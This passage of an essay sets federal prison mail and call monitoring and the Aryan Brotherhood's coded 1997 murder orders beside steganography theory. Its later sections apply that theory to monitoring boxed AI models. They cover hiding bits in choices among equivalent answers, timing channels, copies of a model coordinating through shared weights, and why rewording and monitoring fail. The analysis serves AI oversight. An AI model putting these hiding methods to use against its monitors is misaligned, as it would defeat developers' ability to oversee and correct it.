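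The FBI had trouble hearing even those few calls. It could not connect from its own office to a live call at ADX, so prison staff either played the call through computer speakers beside a speakerphone or taped two telephone handsets together. A bureau official said this had gone on for more than eight years. When the auditors watched a similar arrangement at the federal jail in Manhattan, the translator, listening from Florida, told them he could hear very little. The FBI received a clearer recording afterwards, too late for anyone to cut off the call.

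Communications Management Units are a milder version, run by the bureau itself, for prisoners whose offence or conduct calls for closer monitoring. A prisoner there may send six double-sided sheets to one person each week, make two 15-minute calls a week with staff listening live, and receive up to eight hours of visits a month. The warden may limit email to two messages a week. The units also have microphones to pick up conversations in the cellblock, though staff told the auditors that some of the equipment was not good enough. After the 2006 review, the bureau discussed opening as many as six units. It had opened two by 2018, and in May 2017 they held only 27 of the 534 prisoners on its list of terrorists.

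Both regimes cut off much of the family contact that the bureau otherwise encourages, which is a reason to use them sparingly. But the bureau also had to know which prisoners needed them.

### Choosing whom to watch

In 2006 the bureau counted 146 international terrorists among its prisoners and had 25 of them under Special Administrative Measures. No rule required anyone to consider the measures for the other 121. The Justice Department considered imposing them on a prisoner only when a prosecutor, the FBI or an intelligence agency asked.

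Prisons did not always know whom they were holding. The federal jail in Brooklyn received two terrorism suspects whose paperwork listed only a charge of lying to a federal officer. One of the jail's intelligence officers found out who they were by reading their arrest warrants at the FBI. Staff at the Manhattan jail learned from a news article that one of their prisoners was a high-ranking member of al-Qaeda who had trained as a bodyguard for bin Laden.

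The auditors tested the bureau's list in 2017 and 2018 by comparing it with other government records. They found 28 people in or on their way to the bureau's prisons who seemed to meet its definition of a terrorist but were not on the list. Eighteen of them were on the Justice Department's list of people convicted after international terrorism investigations. The bureau agreed with the auditors about 23 of the 28. It disagreed about three, whom the FBI had placed on the government's terrorist watchlist, and could not assess the other two because a court had sealed their convictions.

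Adding these 28 to the 534 already listed makes them about 5% of the total. The true share may well be higher, because the auditors checked one of their sources, the file of pictures that warns staff about dangerous inmates, at only two prisons, and the Justice Department kept no comparable list of domestic terrorism convictions. Bureau officials said they often had to rely on press coverage or internet searches to find an arriving prisoner's links to terrorism.

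If a terrorist is missing from the list, staff treat him as an ordinary prisoner and read or listen to his messages only occasionally, unless they are watching him for another reason. Listed prisoners can also pass messages through unlisted ones. Staff told the auditors that some listed prisoners tried to do this by using other prisoners' email accounts, and that not every prison had installed the fingerprint readers meant to stop them.

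### Reading the messages

Staff were supposed to read all the mail of listed prisoners. Staff at all ten prisons that the inspectors visited in 2005 said they were not meeting that goal, and staff at seven said they were reading less than a year earlier. The bureau kept no figures on how much mail it read, so nobody knew how large the shortfall was.

The prisons also read a sample of other prisoners' mail, which can uncover a listed prisoner's go-between. The inspectors asked them to count incoming mail for one week in the autumn of 2005, and all the prisons knew that the inspectors would see the figures. Staff at the Brooklyn jail read 0.3% of 8,020 items, or about 24, and staff at the Allenwood penitentiary read 75% of 4,218. The inspectors doubted that Allenwood's two mailroom staff could have read so much carefully, and estimated that they had about 30 seconds a letter. That estimate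 seems too low, since two people working 32 hours each would have had about 73 seconds a letter, but even that is very little time and assumes that they did nothing else all week. The prisons did better with outgoing mail because officers on the night shift had time to read some of it.

The figures for telephone calls are firmer. ADX monitored fewer than half of the calls made by prisoners on its alert list, which included its terrorists and others whom staff thought most likely to be doing something wrong. Over roughly the same period, it monitored nearly all the calls made by prisoners who were on no list. This was probably because officers in the watchtowers could play back ordinary calls during quiet nights, while alert calls went to a small investigative office whose staff were repeatedly given other work. In one week, the technician responsible for monitoring every terrorist at ADX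 spent four of her five working days filling a vacant guard post. The Manhattan jail, which had lost two of its three telephone monitors, listened to three of 1,385 alert calls in August 2005.

The 2020 audit found that staff across the system had opened more than 99% of the 1.7 million emails that high-risk prisoners sent or received over six months. At the seven sites the auditors visited, staff had listened to at least part of all but 44 of these prisoners' roughly 331,000 calls over nearly three years.

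The auditors then checked how long staff had listened. The telephone system marked a call as monitored even if an officer heard only part of it, but it also recorded when the officer moved on to the next call. An officer who began listening to a ten-minute call and opened a different one after two and a half minutes could not have heard the whole conversation. By this test, staff had heard only part of 26% of terrorists' calls and 20% of other high-risk prisoners' calls. In most of those cases, they had heard less than a quarter of the conversation. This test doesn't detect officers who let a recording run while doing something else, and the auditors saw staff listen to calls while reading emails and, in one case, while checking colleagues through security with a television on. One employee admitted choosing one-minute calls from among ordinary prisoners' calls to raise the percentage monitored.

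The prisons counted high-risk prisoners' letters by hand, and the auditors did not fully trust the count. It showed that 2,329 of 2.6 million letters went unread over three years, all but two of them in 2016. In January 2017 an entertainment company's head of security told the bureau that one of these prisoners had written to a television host, claiming allegiance to the Islamic State and saying he was recruiting other prisoners to attack judges and police. As with the letters to Spain, the prison learned of the letter from outsiders.

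### Understanding them

Much of the mail in 2005 was in languages that the people screening it could not read. The bureau relied mainly on employees who volunteered to translate alongside their normal jobs, and it did not test their language skills or check their work. Some wrote a summary, while others scanned a letter and returned it marked "OK". The shortage of translators was worst for Spanish, the most common foreign language in federal prisons. One lieutenant said of foreign-language calls, "we operate on faith". A lieutenant at another prison asked a second Spanish speaker to look over a translation and learned that it was wrong.

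Knowing Arabic was not always enough to understand what a prisoner meant. A translator who was a native Arabic speaker told the inspectors about a prisoner who said he was waiting for some "green olives", which meant money in the translator's home country. Another translator might have thought he meant food. The ADX employee who had handled the terrorists' Arabic mail since 2001 had no training in intelligence work for most of that time. When one of the prison's investigators tried to get him trained, the bureau replied that training was for the investigative staff.

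The prison's investigators were used to looking for drugs and gang violence. The inspectors found that little of the investigators' training dealt with terrorism and none of it explained how to analyse a terrorist's mail. This best explains why, when they learned from Spain that their prisoners were writing to jailed extremists, they did not see why it mattered and did not act on it.

### Reading them too late

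Under Special Administrative Measures, the FBI had 14 days to clear a letter in English and 60 days if it needed translating or might be in code. Staff in at least three of the prisons reported waiting 6 to 18 months for Arabic translations. Allenwood sent the FBI nine letters between April 2004 and August 2005 and got no translations until November 2005. The FBI said it did not have enough Arabic translators for all its counterterrorism work.

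The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General warned in its summary that people outside might carry out a plan before anyone had translated the message describing it. That risk was smaller for letters, because the prison could not send or deliver them until the FBI had finished translating them. Prisoners and their families had to wait for their mail, and the inspectors called the delay unreasonable. The delay also created pressure to release mail untranslated. When one prison investigator asked about a late translation, an FBI agent told him to give the prisoner the mail, although nobody at the FBI knew what it said.

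Staff were supposed to review every email to or from a high-risk prisoner before it went through, but the auditors found that the system released each one after an hour, read or not, unless staff had put it on hold. An hour is little time to review an email in Arabic. When reviewers fall behind, anyone who screens an AI system's output before delivery has to choose between making users wait and releasing messages unread, in which case later review can only show what has already gone out.

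### A search through unread email

Federal prisoners sent and received more than 810 million emails between January 2015 and mid-September 2017, or about 820,000 a day. Staff could read only a small part of these, so the bureau had a national list of key words that the system highlighted when somebody opened a message. The list had once run to four pages, but officials said they had cut it severely because it flagged too many emails that did not need a closer look.

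To see what the bureau might be missing, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General ran its own search. It started with 32 terms and cut them to ten by dropping the broader ones. The search covered six months of email to and from all prisoners, not only terrorists, and found more than 7,000 messages that nobody had read. The auditors read 100 of them and judged that eight deserved further review. In four of the eight, prisoners asked for publications by extremist writers. One concerned a struggle to lead a prison's religious group, and one was an attempt to get round the email rules. The other two included talk of preparing for war and striking the enemy first.

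A counterterrorism officer then reviewed the eight emails for the bureau and referred three so that the prisoners concerned would be monitored further. The bureau later stopped monitoring two of these prisoners, and the third left prison. The audit does not report that any of the emails was part of a plot.

The 8% rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 7,000 emails were worrying, because the auditors drew ten emails for each word, however many emails contained it. A word found in a few dozen emails would therefore count as much in the sample as one found in thousands. The auditors say that their results can't be projected beyond the sample. The search also can't show how many dangerous emails contained none of the ten words.

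At two minutes an email, one person could have read all 7,000 in only about six weeks. But the auditors had kept the number that low by dropping the broader search terms, and they had no way of knowing what those terms would have found.

### False alarms when harmful messages are rare

A false alarm is a harmless message that screening flags as suspicious. When nearly all messages are harmless, even an accurate screen will produce far more false alarms than real ones. Let *h* be the share of messages that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful messages that the screen flags, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged messages that are really harmful is then

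*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

The volume of 820,000 prison emails a day comes from the audit, but the other figures here are guesses, since nobody has measured them. If one email in 100,000 is harmful and software flags 90% of those, it would flag about seven of the eight or so harmful emails sent each day. If it also flagged 1% of harmless emails, staff would have about 8,200 false alarms to check each day, which would take about 270 hours at two minutes each.

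The last row of the table covers only high-risk prisoners, who sent and received about 9,500 emails a day according to the audit. This row is based on the assumption that half of all harmful emails are theirs.

| Emails screened | Harmless emails flagged | Harmful emails flagged per day | False alarms per day | Reviewer hours per day | Flags checked for each harmful email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
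| All prisoners | 1% | 7.4 | 8,200 | 274 | About 1,100 |
| All prisoners | 0.1% | 7.4 | 820 | 28 | About 110 |
| High-risk prisoners | 1% | 3.7 | 95 | 3.3 | About 27 |

In the first row, the prisons need 34 people working eight-hour shifts, and each of them will see a harmful email about once every four or five days. They probably won't all stay alert. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would remove nine tenths of the work. For half of the flagged emails to be harmful, the software could flag only about one in 110,000 harmless emails.

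A good list of high-risk prisoners helps nearly as much as better software. Screening only those prisoners' emails takes a little over three hours a day, but it misses half of the harmful emails. It also depends on the list being complete, and the auditors had just found 28 people who should have been on it but weren't. Reading all 9,500 emails, as the bureau's policy requires, would take about 316 hours a day at the same two minutes each, or 40 people who did nothing else. This partly explains why staff read emails while listening to calls.

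The auditors' own search did better than any row of the table, with eight of its 100 emails worth a second look. One reason may be that they chose their search words well. Another is that their standard was low, since a request for an extremist book counted. If only the three referrals count as hits, the other 97 emails were false alarms.

### What the bureau changed

The bureau began making changes before the inspectors published their 2006 review. In 2005 it hired three full-time Arabic translators at ADX, the first at any of its prisons, and it raised its spending on outside translation from about $47,000 to $743,000 in a year. It started a counterterrorism unit and built a database to show when several prisoners were in touch with the same address or phone number. The analyst who ran the database said that one such match led to an FBI investigation and, he believed, an arrest. The bureau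 also drafted limits on the mail, calls and visits of terrorists who were not under Special Administrative Measures.

Monitoring of alert calls rose quickly after the inspectors visited. Of the eight prisons that had fallen well short, six improved markedly within months and three reached 100%. Some of the improvement came from orders to listen to more calls and from restored staff posts, and some came from removing names from the alert lists. Removing names may be sensible if they did not belong there, but it can bring a prison to 100% without staff listening to more calls.

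The bureau was short of money throughout. Over the ten years to 2006, the number of federal prisoners grew by 70% and the number of staff by 14%, and the bureau's director said that he could not carry out all of the plans. The bureau then added to its own work by expanding email, which it had offered at 11 prisons in 2006, to all of its prisons by 2009. It expected prisoners to send fewer letters as a result, but at 17 prisons that had introduced email, paper mail fell only slightly, so staff had to read both.

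Later figures show some improvement. Staff monitored about 14% of all federal prisoners' calls in the 2005 financial year, up from 3.5% in the 1990s, and by 2017 they were opening almost all emails and telephone calls from listed prisoners. There is less evidence that they understood more of them. The audit still found untranslated foreign-language video calls, because staff at that prison did not know how to send them for translation. Neither report counts crimes that prisoners directed or encouraged from inside, so neither can show whether the extra screening prevented any.

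The Justice Department and the bureau accepted all 19 of the 2020 audit's recommendations, including an end to the automatic release of high-risk prisoners' email and an alert for calls that staff had heard only in part. These changes were still promises when the audit came out in March 2020, and the inspector general had not closed any of the recommendations. The bureau has since hired Leo Technologies, whose software could shorten the wait for a translator, but investigators at ADX would not have learned from it why letters to Spanish prisons mattered.

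## A hidden message that ordered killings in 1997, and the theory of hidden messages

In 1997, two leaders of a prison gang at ADX Florence ordered a war on a rival gang. They wrote some of their messages so that staff could read every word and still see nothing wrong. The letters that Mohammed Salameh and the other bombers began sending to extremists in Spain five years later got out largely because nobody read or translated them properly.

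The gang was the Aryan Brotherhood, which white prisoners in California formed in the 1960s and which later spread to federal prisons. According to the appeal court's opinion, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Bingham* (2011), a commission of three men decided on killings by majority vote. Two of them, Barry Mills and Tyler Bingham, were both at Florence and could declare a war without the consent of the third, Al Benton, who was at Lewisburg.

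Prisoners carried messages between prisons when officials transferred them. In January 1997 about a dozen members of the DC Blacks, another gang, attacked six white prisoners at Marion in Illinois. Officials moved one Brotherhood member from Marion to Florence to keep him from retaliating, and there he used the drainage pipes that connected his cell to Mills's to tell Mills about the fighting. That winter officials also moved a prisoner from Lewisburg to Marion, and he carried a message telling members there "to get ready".

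The leaders agreed on a code in advance. Mills would write that a baby was a boy if they chose war, or a girl if they called it off. That summer he wrote that he did not yet know which it would be.

On 14 August Bingham received a message from Mills that the war was on and that Lewisburg should know. He wrote "War with DC Blacks" in invisible ink and gave the note to a go-between, Ronald Slocum, to send to Lewisburg. Three days later, another member, Jonathan McGinley, pressed Bingham to make sure that Mills had meant it. McGinley wrote out a letter to Mills for Bingham, announcing the birth of a grandson, "a strapping eight pound seven ounce baby boy". The baby's weight referred to section 187 of California's penal code, which covers murder. McGinley also mixed cursive and printed letters to form a cipher asking Mills to confirm the order.

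Slocum delivered the note to Benton on 27 August. Benton telephoned him to check the reason for the war. Slocum could not confirm it, but Benton went ahead anyway. The next day Benton and other members stabbed Frank Joyner and Abdul Salaam to death. They also wounded Byron Ball, who had been playing Monopoly with Joyner. The Los Angeles Times' *Four in Aryan Brotherhood Guilty* put the number of prisoners stabbed at six.

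Bingham had ordered two more killings at Florence. Officials there prevented them by locking all the gang's members in isolation cells after the Lewisburg attack. The members kept exchanging messages, and Bingham told one of them that he had given the order and that the war was on everywhere. The lockdown apparently worked because it kept the attackers away from their victims. Officials could separate them only because the people receiving the orders were prisoners too.

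Some later accounts conflate the messages. *Criminal Codes and Ciphers* (Olson, 2008) describes an enciphered order that led to killings and assaults across the country. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Intelligence Report Special Edition Aryan Prison Gangs* (2014) draws on the indictment to describe a declaration of war through coded calls and an old cipher of Francis Bacon's. According to the court, the cipher was in the letter to Mills, and the gang killed no DC Blacks outside Lewisburg. The note that reached Benton was in plain English, so staff could have read and stopped it if they had had a reason to heat the paper.

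### Proving what the messages meant

A grand jury indicted 40 people in 2002. Mills, Bingham and two lesser leaders went on trial in Santa Ana, California, in 2006. Over five months, jurors heard taped calls and saw coded messages, including the one in invisible ink, as Michigan Public's *Trial of Aryan Brotherhood Leaders Wraps Up* reported. The jury convicted all four in July. It then split over the death penalty, voting nine to three to execute Mills and eight to four to spare Bingham, so both received life sentences. By August, 19 of the 40 had made plea bargains, according to the ADL's *Four Aryan Brotherhood Leaders Convicted in California* (2006). Prosecutors also won convictions against two of the Lewisburg attackers, Henry Houston and Wayne Bridgewater. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Houston* (2011) summarises their appeal.

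Bingham's lawyers argued that the note to Lewisburg was a warning that the DC Blacks might attack, and that the news of a grandson had no meaning of its own. The note's four words fit either reading, as did some of the calls. In a taped call the day after the killings, one member told another that he had heard the dead were white. Defence lawyers said that if this proved anything, it was that members were warning each other about racial tension.

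Prosecutors relied on people involved in the plan to explain the messages. Benton testified that he had taken the note as an order to kill. He said he had disagreed with the war, but that two votes were enough. McGinley testified that Bingham had from the start understood Mills's message as a declaration of war. Another former member said Bingham had told him that the order meant killing DC Blacks. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury was entitled to believe these witnesses.

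These witnesses had strong reasons to help the prosecution. Benton, who had stabbed one of the victims, received nine years when he could have faced execution. Most of the others received money or shorter sentences, and Mills's lawyer said that many had lived in one unit at Florence where they could compare stories. Some testimony about an earlier murder also seems to conflict with the prison's records. A witness said that the gang had rejected rat poison because it had failed on another prisoner, but according to housing records, that poisoning happened at least seven weeks after the murder. The evidence about the 1997 order is stronger, since the witnesses' account matches the letters and the killings came a day after the note arrived. But prosecutors had nine years and the help of the man who received the note, while a mail reader at Florence or Lewisburg would have had only the text and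 at most 13 days.

While the jury considered the death penalty, the two sides also disagreed about whether any prison could hold these men, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prison Gang Leaders Get Life Terms*. The prosecutor pointed out that they had started a war from the country's most secure prison. A defence lawyer replied that the Bureau of Prisons had since improved its security enough to intercept anything they sent. The many alert calls that went unheard at ADX in 2005 make the defence's claim hard to believe.

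### How investigators find and break inmates' codes

The FBI Laboratory has a unit for handwritten codes. According to the FBI's *Cryptanalysis and Racketeering Records*, it works on letters, diaries, ledgers and emails. In 2008 Olson, one of the bureau's cryptanalysts, described it as the only laboratory unit in the country with professionally trained law enforcement codebreakers. The unit can't screen the nation's prison mail, so it depends on somebody elsewhere noticing that a document looks odd.

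A letter in an obvious cipher looks odd, which draws attention to the fact that the writer is hiding something. Joseph Smith, in jail awaiting trial for the murder of an 11-year-old girl in Florida, sent his brother a page of numbers and symbols. The FBI's *Code Breakers* (2006) reports that the bureau's analysts solved it quickly, though not easily, and found references to moving the body and hiding evidence.

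The same unit failed to decipher more than 30 lines of notes found in the pockets of a murdered man named McCormick, who was not a prisoner. His family said he had written that way since boyhood, and nobody knew whether anyone else could read it, according to Eurasia Review's *FBI Asks Public To Help Crack Code To Solve Murder*. In its appeal to the public, reproduced in *FBI Help Solve Open Murder Case Part 2* (2011), the bureau said its examiners needed another sample of the same system, or a similar one, for comparison. A prisoner who writes every week in one cipher gives examiners many samples, if the prison keeps copies.

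Olson (2000), in *Analysis of Criminal Codes and Ciphers*, divides secret writing into codes and ciphers. A cipher replaces or rearranges letters, so the patterns of ordinary language tend to be detectable if there is enough text. A code gives a word or phrase an agreed meaning, and a phrase that appears only once has no pattern to find. Investigators generally need somebody who knows the code, as prosecutors did with "baby boy". *Gangster Mail*, an article in the trade magazine Law Officer, describes many gang codes as very sophisticated and others as crude. These are only the codes that somebody noticed, so the best ones are probably better than the article suggests.

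### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, gave this situation its standard form. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden reads everything and passes on only what looks innocent. He also hopes to fool one prisoner with a forged or altered message. The prisoners accept these terms because they need to plan an escape, and they must hide the plan in messages that the warden will approve.

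In the usual version, the two prisoners already share a secret. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) adds the usual cryptographic assumption that the warden knows the method and lacks only the secret key. By that standard the Brotherhood's codes were poor, because they worked only until staff learned of them, and one defector could reveal them all.

Simmons was thinking about arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, how many missiles were there but not where they were. The host country had to be able to read every report to check that it contained nothing extra, and the other country had to be sure that the host had not forged it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how a sensor could still leak information under these rules. Suppose every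 report has two valid encrypted forms that decode to the same text. The host decodes whichever one arrives and finds the text it expected. The other country can tell the two forms apart, so it learns one extra bit from which form the sensor sent.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary writing. If a sender can choose among *m* messages that the warden considers equivalent, the choice can carry up to log₂ *m* bits. A choice between two wordings can carry one bit, and a choice among 1,024 can carry ten.

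### Covert channels

Messages can also leak without any text at all. Butler Lampson, whose example of a program hiding data in its bill came up earlier, sorted such leaks into three kinds. In Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, storage channels are places where a confined program can write something for another program to read later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". A program might, for instance, slow the whole computer down and speed it up again while an accomplice watches. (Computer scientists have since extended the term to storage as well.)

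The Brotherhood used covert channels in Lampson's sense. According to the Ninth Circuit, members in isolation answered messages by doing a set number of push-ups or sit-ups, which the other party could see on the prison's closed-circuit television. Monitoring mail and calls would not have revealed these replies.

Lampson considered total isolation sufficient but impractical, because a program has to make requests of the computer it runs on, and even innocent-looking requests can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer decide everything the program puts into a channel. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse it. The computer would also have to hold the program to an agreed pattern of activity, even if that meant slowing it down. Restricting only the form of the bill could cut its leak to a few bits or tens of bits,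 but eliminating the leak required far more.

A boxed AI's answer is a legitimate channel, and the time it takes to answer is a covert one. A developer can close most of the timing channel by releasing answers on a fixed schedule. The text is harder to deal with because the developer wants its content.

### How detectable a hidden message is

Anderson and Petitcolas suggested calling a hiding method secure if the warden cannot tell altered messages from innocent ones. In the same year, the cryptographer Christian Cachin turned this idea into a number. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the message *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a sender who is hiding something writes it. Cachin measured detectability by the relative entropy between the two,

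*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ (*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages. *D* is zero if the two kinds of sender write every message equally often, and it grows as their habits diverge. At zero, a warden with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess.

A warden can make two kinds of mistake, flagging an innocent message or missing an altered one. Cachin proved that *D* limits how rare both mistakes can be at once. If the warden raises no false alarms, the share of altered messages he misses, β, is at least 2^(−*D*).

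In the proof, the warden sorts messages into two piles, flagged and passed. Sorting cannot add information, so the relative entropy between innocent and altered messages, judged by pile alone, is at most *D*. He never flags an innocent message, so the passed pile holds all of those, along with a share β of the altered ones. The relative entropy judged by pile is therefore log₂(1/β). Since this is at most *D*, β ≥ 2^(−*D*).

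If *D* is 0.1 bits, the warden misses at least 93% of altered messages. At 1 bit he misses at least half, and at 10 bits at least one in a thousand. A warden who insists on no false alarms will often do worse than these minimums and miss everything, because he can flag only messages that no innocent person would write, and a careful sender avoids those. Accepting some false alarms lets him catch more, but harmless messages may then make up nearly all of what he has to check, as with prison email.

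Calculating Cachin's measure, *D*, requires knowing both sets of probabilities. Nobody at a prison knows how likely a given prisoner is to write a given letter, so nobody could calculate *D* for Bingham's letter. The measure is more useful for working out what would help a warden in principle, such as more text from the same sender.

### The square-root law

Suppose that a sender hides a message by altering *k* words in a text of *n* words, and that the alterations make some words slightly more common than usual. When the altered share *k*/*n* is small, the relative entropy per word is roughly proportional to its square. Over the whole text this gives

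*D* ≈ *c* · *n* · (*k*/*n*)² = *c* · *k*²/*n*,

where *c* depends on how conspicuous each alteration is. To keep *D* constant as the text gets longer, the sender can increase *k* only in proportion to the square root of *n*. This is the square-root law. The ordinary random variation in how often a word appears also grows with √*n*, so about that many alterations can blend in.

The table uses an invented value for *c* of 0.1.

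| Words in the text | Words altered | Share altered | *D* in bits | Least share missed with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.1% |

A text a hundred times longer can safely hold only ten times as many alterations. A sender who keeps altering 1% of the words becomes much easier to catch as the text grows, because a warden who has a long text and tolerates a few false alarms can get close to the minimum in the last column. The hidden message can be somewhat longer than the number of alterations, since their positions also carry information. The limit on safe alterations would help a developer who logs everything a model writes.

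*The square root law of steganographic capacity* tested the law on three real hiding methods and found results close to the prediction. The law applies to imperfect hiding, and Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, treats perfect hiding separately. If the sender can match the statistics of innocent messages exactly, *D* is zero however long the text is, and the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the text's length. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that an exact match is unlikely for complicated material such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows its statistics perfectly.

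Other researchers are more cautious about how widely the law applies. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because they rest on fairly restrictive assumptions about what the sender can do. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that the law can fail when the sender can write the innocent text as well as alter it.

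Prisoners and language models both write their own text, but a prisoner has only a rough idea of how often he uses each word. A language model calculates a probability for every word it might write next, so there are exact statistics for its normal output. The model may not be able to use those figures to hide something, but the argument that nobody knows the statistics is still weaker for a model than for a photograph. The developer can calculate the same figures, which helps a warden detect clumsy hiding but not a message hidden in text that matches the statistics. I would therefore not rely on the square-root law to limit a capable model.

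### A phrase that carries one bit

The law matters even less when the hidden message is very short. For example, a leader and a lieutenant might agree, before guards separate them, that a letter with news of a baby boy means "go" and one with news of a girl means "wait". The lieutenant already knows the victim, the place and the weapon. If the two orders are equally likely, the letter carries one bit. If the lieutenant already thought "go" had a 90% chance, it carries only 0.47 bits on average. As Schroeder de Witt warned, a leak this small can still do great harm.

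Now suppose that the leader would have announced a birth in any case. About half of all babies are boys, so if "go" and "wait" are equally likely, his letters have the same statistics as an honest grandfather's. *D* is then zero, and the warden can't tell the two apart, however carefully he reads. If the leader chooses "go" nine times in ten, *D* rises to 0.74 bits per letter, and a warden who saw twenty such letters might notice too many boys, but he is unlikely to see that many. A warden who refuses to raise false alarms will miss the code every time, because innocent people also announce the births of grandsons.

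Most prisoners seldom announce births, so a warden who has learned the phrase has a chance of spotting the message. High-risk federal prisoners sent and received 9,500 emails each day. If one innocent email in a thousand mentions a new baby, flagging every such email would produce nine or ten false alarms a day, which staff could easily check. But without an informant, staff would have no reason to look for mentions of babies rather than birthdays, football scores or the weather.

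Officers might do better by comparing letters with what they know about the writer. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mills had been in prison continuously since the 1970s and had only one known relative, yet in the summer of 1997 he was writing about a baby that he hoped would be a girl. Someone who knew his file might have questioned the reference to a baby. Bingham had three sons, so a grandson was more plausible, though a call to the family could have shown whether he had one. These clues are easier to see in hindsight than they would have been for an officer with thousands of letters to read.

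### Rewriting messages

A passive warden only reads messages and reports or blocks the ones he suspects, while an active warden changes messages. Anderson and Petitcolas give several examples of postal censors who did this, including one who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had destroyed a code that depended on the exact word, and the recipient's question revealed that the code existed. The change would have made no difference if the correspondents had agreed that any news of the father's death was the signal.

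Bingham's messages show the same distinction. The table shows what would have happened to each message if staff had kept the original and sent on a new version.

| How the message was hidden | Staff type out the visible text | Staff summarise it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible ink | Removed | Removed |
| Cipher in the handwriting | Removed | Removed |
| Eight pounds seven ounces, for section 187 | Survives | Removed if they leave out the weight |
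| "Baby boy", for war | Survives | Survives |

A message has both a meaning and a wording. If the person rewriting it understands the meaning, puts the original away and chooses new words independently, the new wording cannot depend on anything hidden in the old one, so the recipient can learn only what the meaning conveys. But the signal in Bingham's letter was part of its meaning. A faithful summary has to mention that the baby was a boy, so staff could remove the signal only by leaving out the birth or lying about it.

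A warden who knows the code may want to forge or change messages. English agents who had broken the cipher of Mary, Queen of Scots, added a forged postscript to one of her letters, asking for the names of the six men who were to kill Elizabeth, and so learned them. At Florence, staff could have called off the war by changing "boy" to "girl". But they would have needed to know the code already, and in that case they could have locked up the gang's members.

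Rewriting can destroy a message hidden in the wording even without such knowledge. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that if a hidden channel has no secret key to protect it, the number of changes needed to ruin it grows no faster than the square root of the text's length, so a warden can destroy a message spread over a longer text by changing a smaller share of it. With a secret key, the sender can hide which parts of a text matter, and a warden who makes only small random changes may reduce the hidden message without removing it. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that a warden can block the channel completely only if he understands as well as the sender does which parts of the message can vary, and can separate them from the content. In their example, a story's plot depends on the places it mentions, so a censor could not change the places without reworking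 the plot.

In a prison, rewriting every letter by hand would cost even more than reading it, and a warden who distorts too much without evidence may violate the prisoner's rights. An AI developer can use software to reword text cheaply and doesn't face the same problem with rights. Rewording works for a paragraph of advice, but it can break a computer program or a proof, where small differences matter. The developer also has to trust the rewording software.

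Hidden messages are harder to prevent when a question has more than one good answer. A model asked for a business plan can choose among many sensible products, cities and suppliers, and it could hide a message in those choices, which a faithful rewrite would preserve. It couldn't do this in the meaning of a correct answer about the capital of France, because only one answer is correct. Lampson's remedy would be to take the choices away from the model, for example by having it score a list of options that somebody else has written. The scores could still leak some information, but much less than an essay could.

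### What could replace the prisoners' earlier agreement

The Brotherhood's leaders had agreed on much more than a phrase. Members knew who could order a war, what it required of them, and that the gang might kill them if they disobeyed. Even so, they kept checking. Bingham had another member confirm that the first message came from Mills, then wrote to Mills, and Benton telephoned Slocum. Each check meant getting another message past the staff, and the letter to Mills became evidence.

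A boxed AI that wanted help from someone outside would need a signal that both recognised, a shared understanding of what the signal asked for, and a partner with a reason to act. Cryptography can help with the signal. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that published encryption keys can sometimes replace a secret agreed in advance, but the receiver still has to be looking for a message, and the keys do not provide a shared plan or a willing partner.

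Copies of one model start with the same weights, and therefore with the same knowledge and much the same habits. Two of them might settle on the same signal without ever having communicated, because each would find it the obvious choice. Strangers can occasionally do this, and identical copies should manage it more often. The copies would probably also have similar aims, so if one were willing to work against its developer, others in similar circumstances might be too. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that some language models can hide small amounts of information in ordinary-looking text, though not reliably.

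Copies would still lack some of what Bingham and Benton had. Each copy has access only to its own conversation, so the receiver might not recognize that the text came from a copy, and might lack information the sender had gained since it started running. A signal such as "go" is useful only if both copies already associate it with the same action, and copies with different instructions and tasks may not. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Similarly, a developer can stop a model from building up an agreement over time by erasing its memory between conversations, but this does not remove whatever the copies share in their weights.

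The developer has the model's weights too, an advantage no warden had. Prosecutors had to offer Benton a nine-year sentence to find out what the note meant to him, but a developer can show a suspicious text to a fresh copy of the model thousands of times, in different settings, and see how it responds. If the copies' only shared secret is in their weights, the developer has it as well, although nobody can yet simply read such a secret out of a model. A copy willing to send hidden messages might also conceal that it had recognised one, so it seems unwise to rely on copies of a model to monitor one another. A different model is less likely to share their signals, and it could also reword what one copy sends to another wherever the task allows.

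## Lawyers who carried messages for a Dutch crime leader

The leaders of the Aryan Brotherhood wrote in code because prison staff could read their letters. Staff are usually not allowed to listen when a prisoner talks to his lawyer, so the prisoner does not need a code. Dutch courts have convicted two lawyers of carrying messages for Ridouan Taghi, who ran a drug trafficking organisation, and prosecutors intend to put a third on trial.

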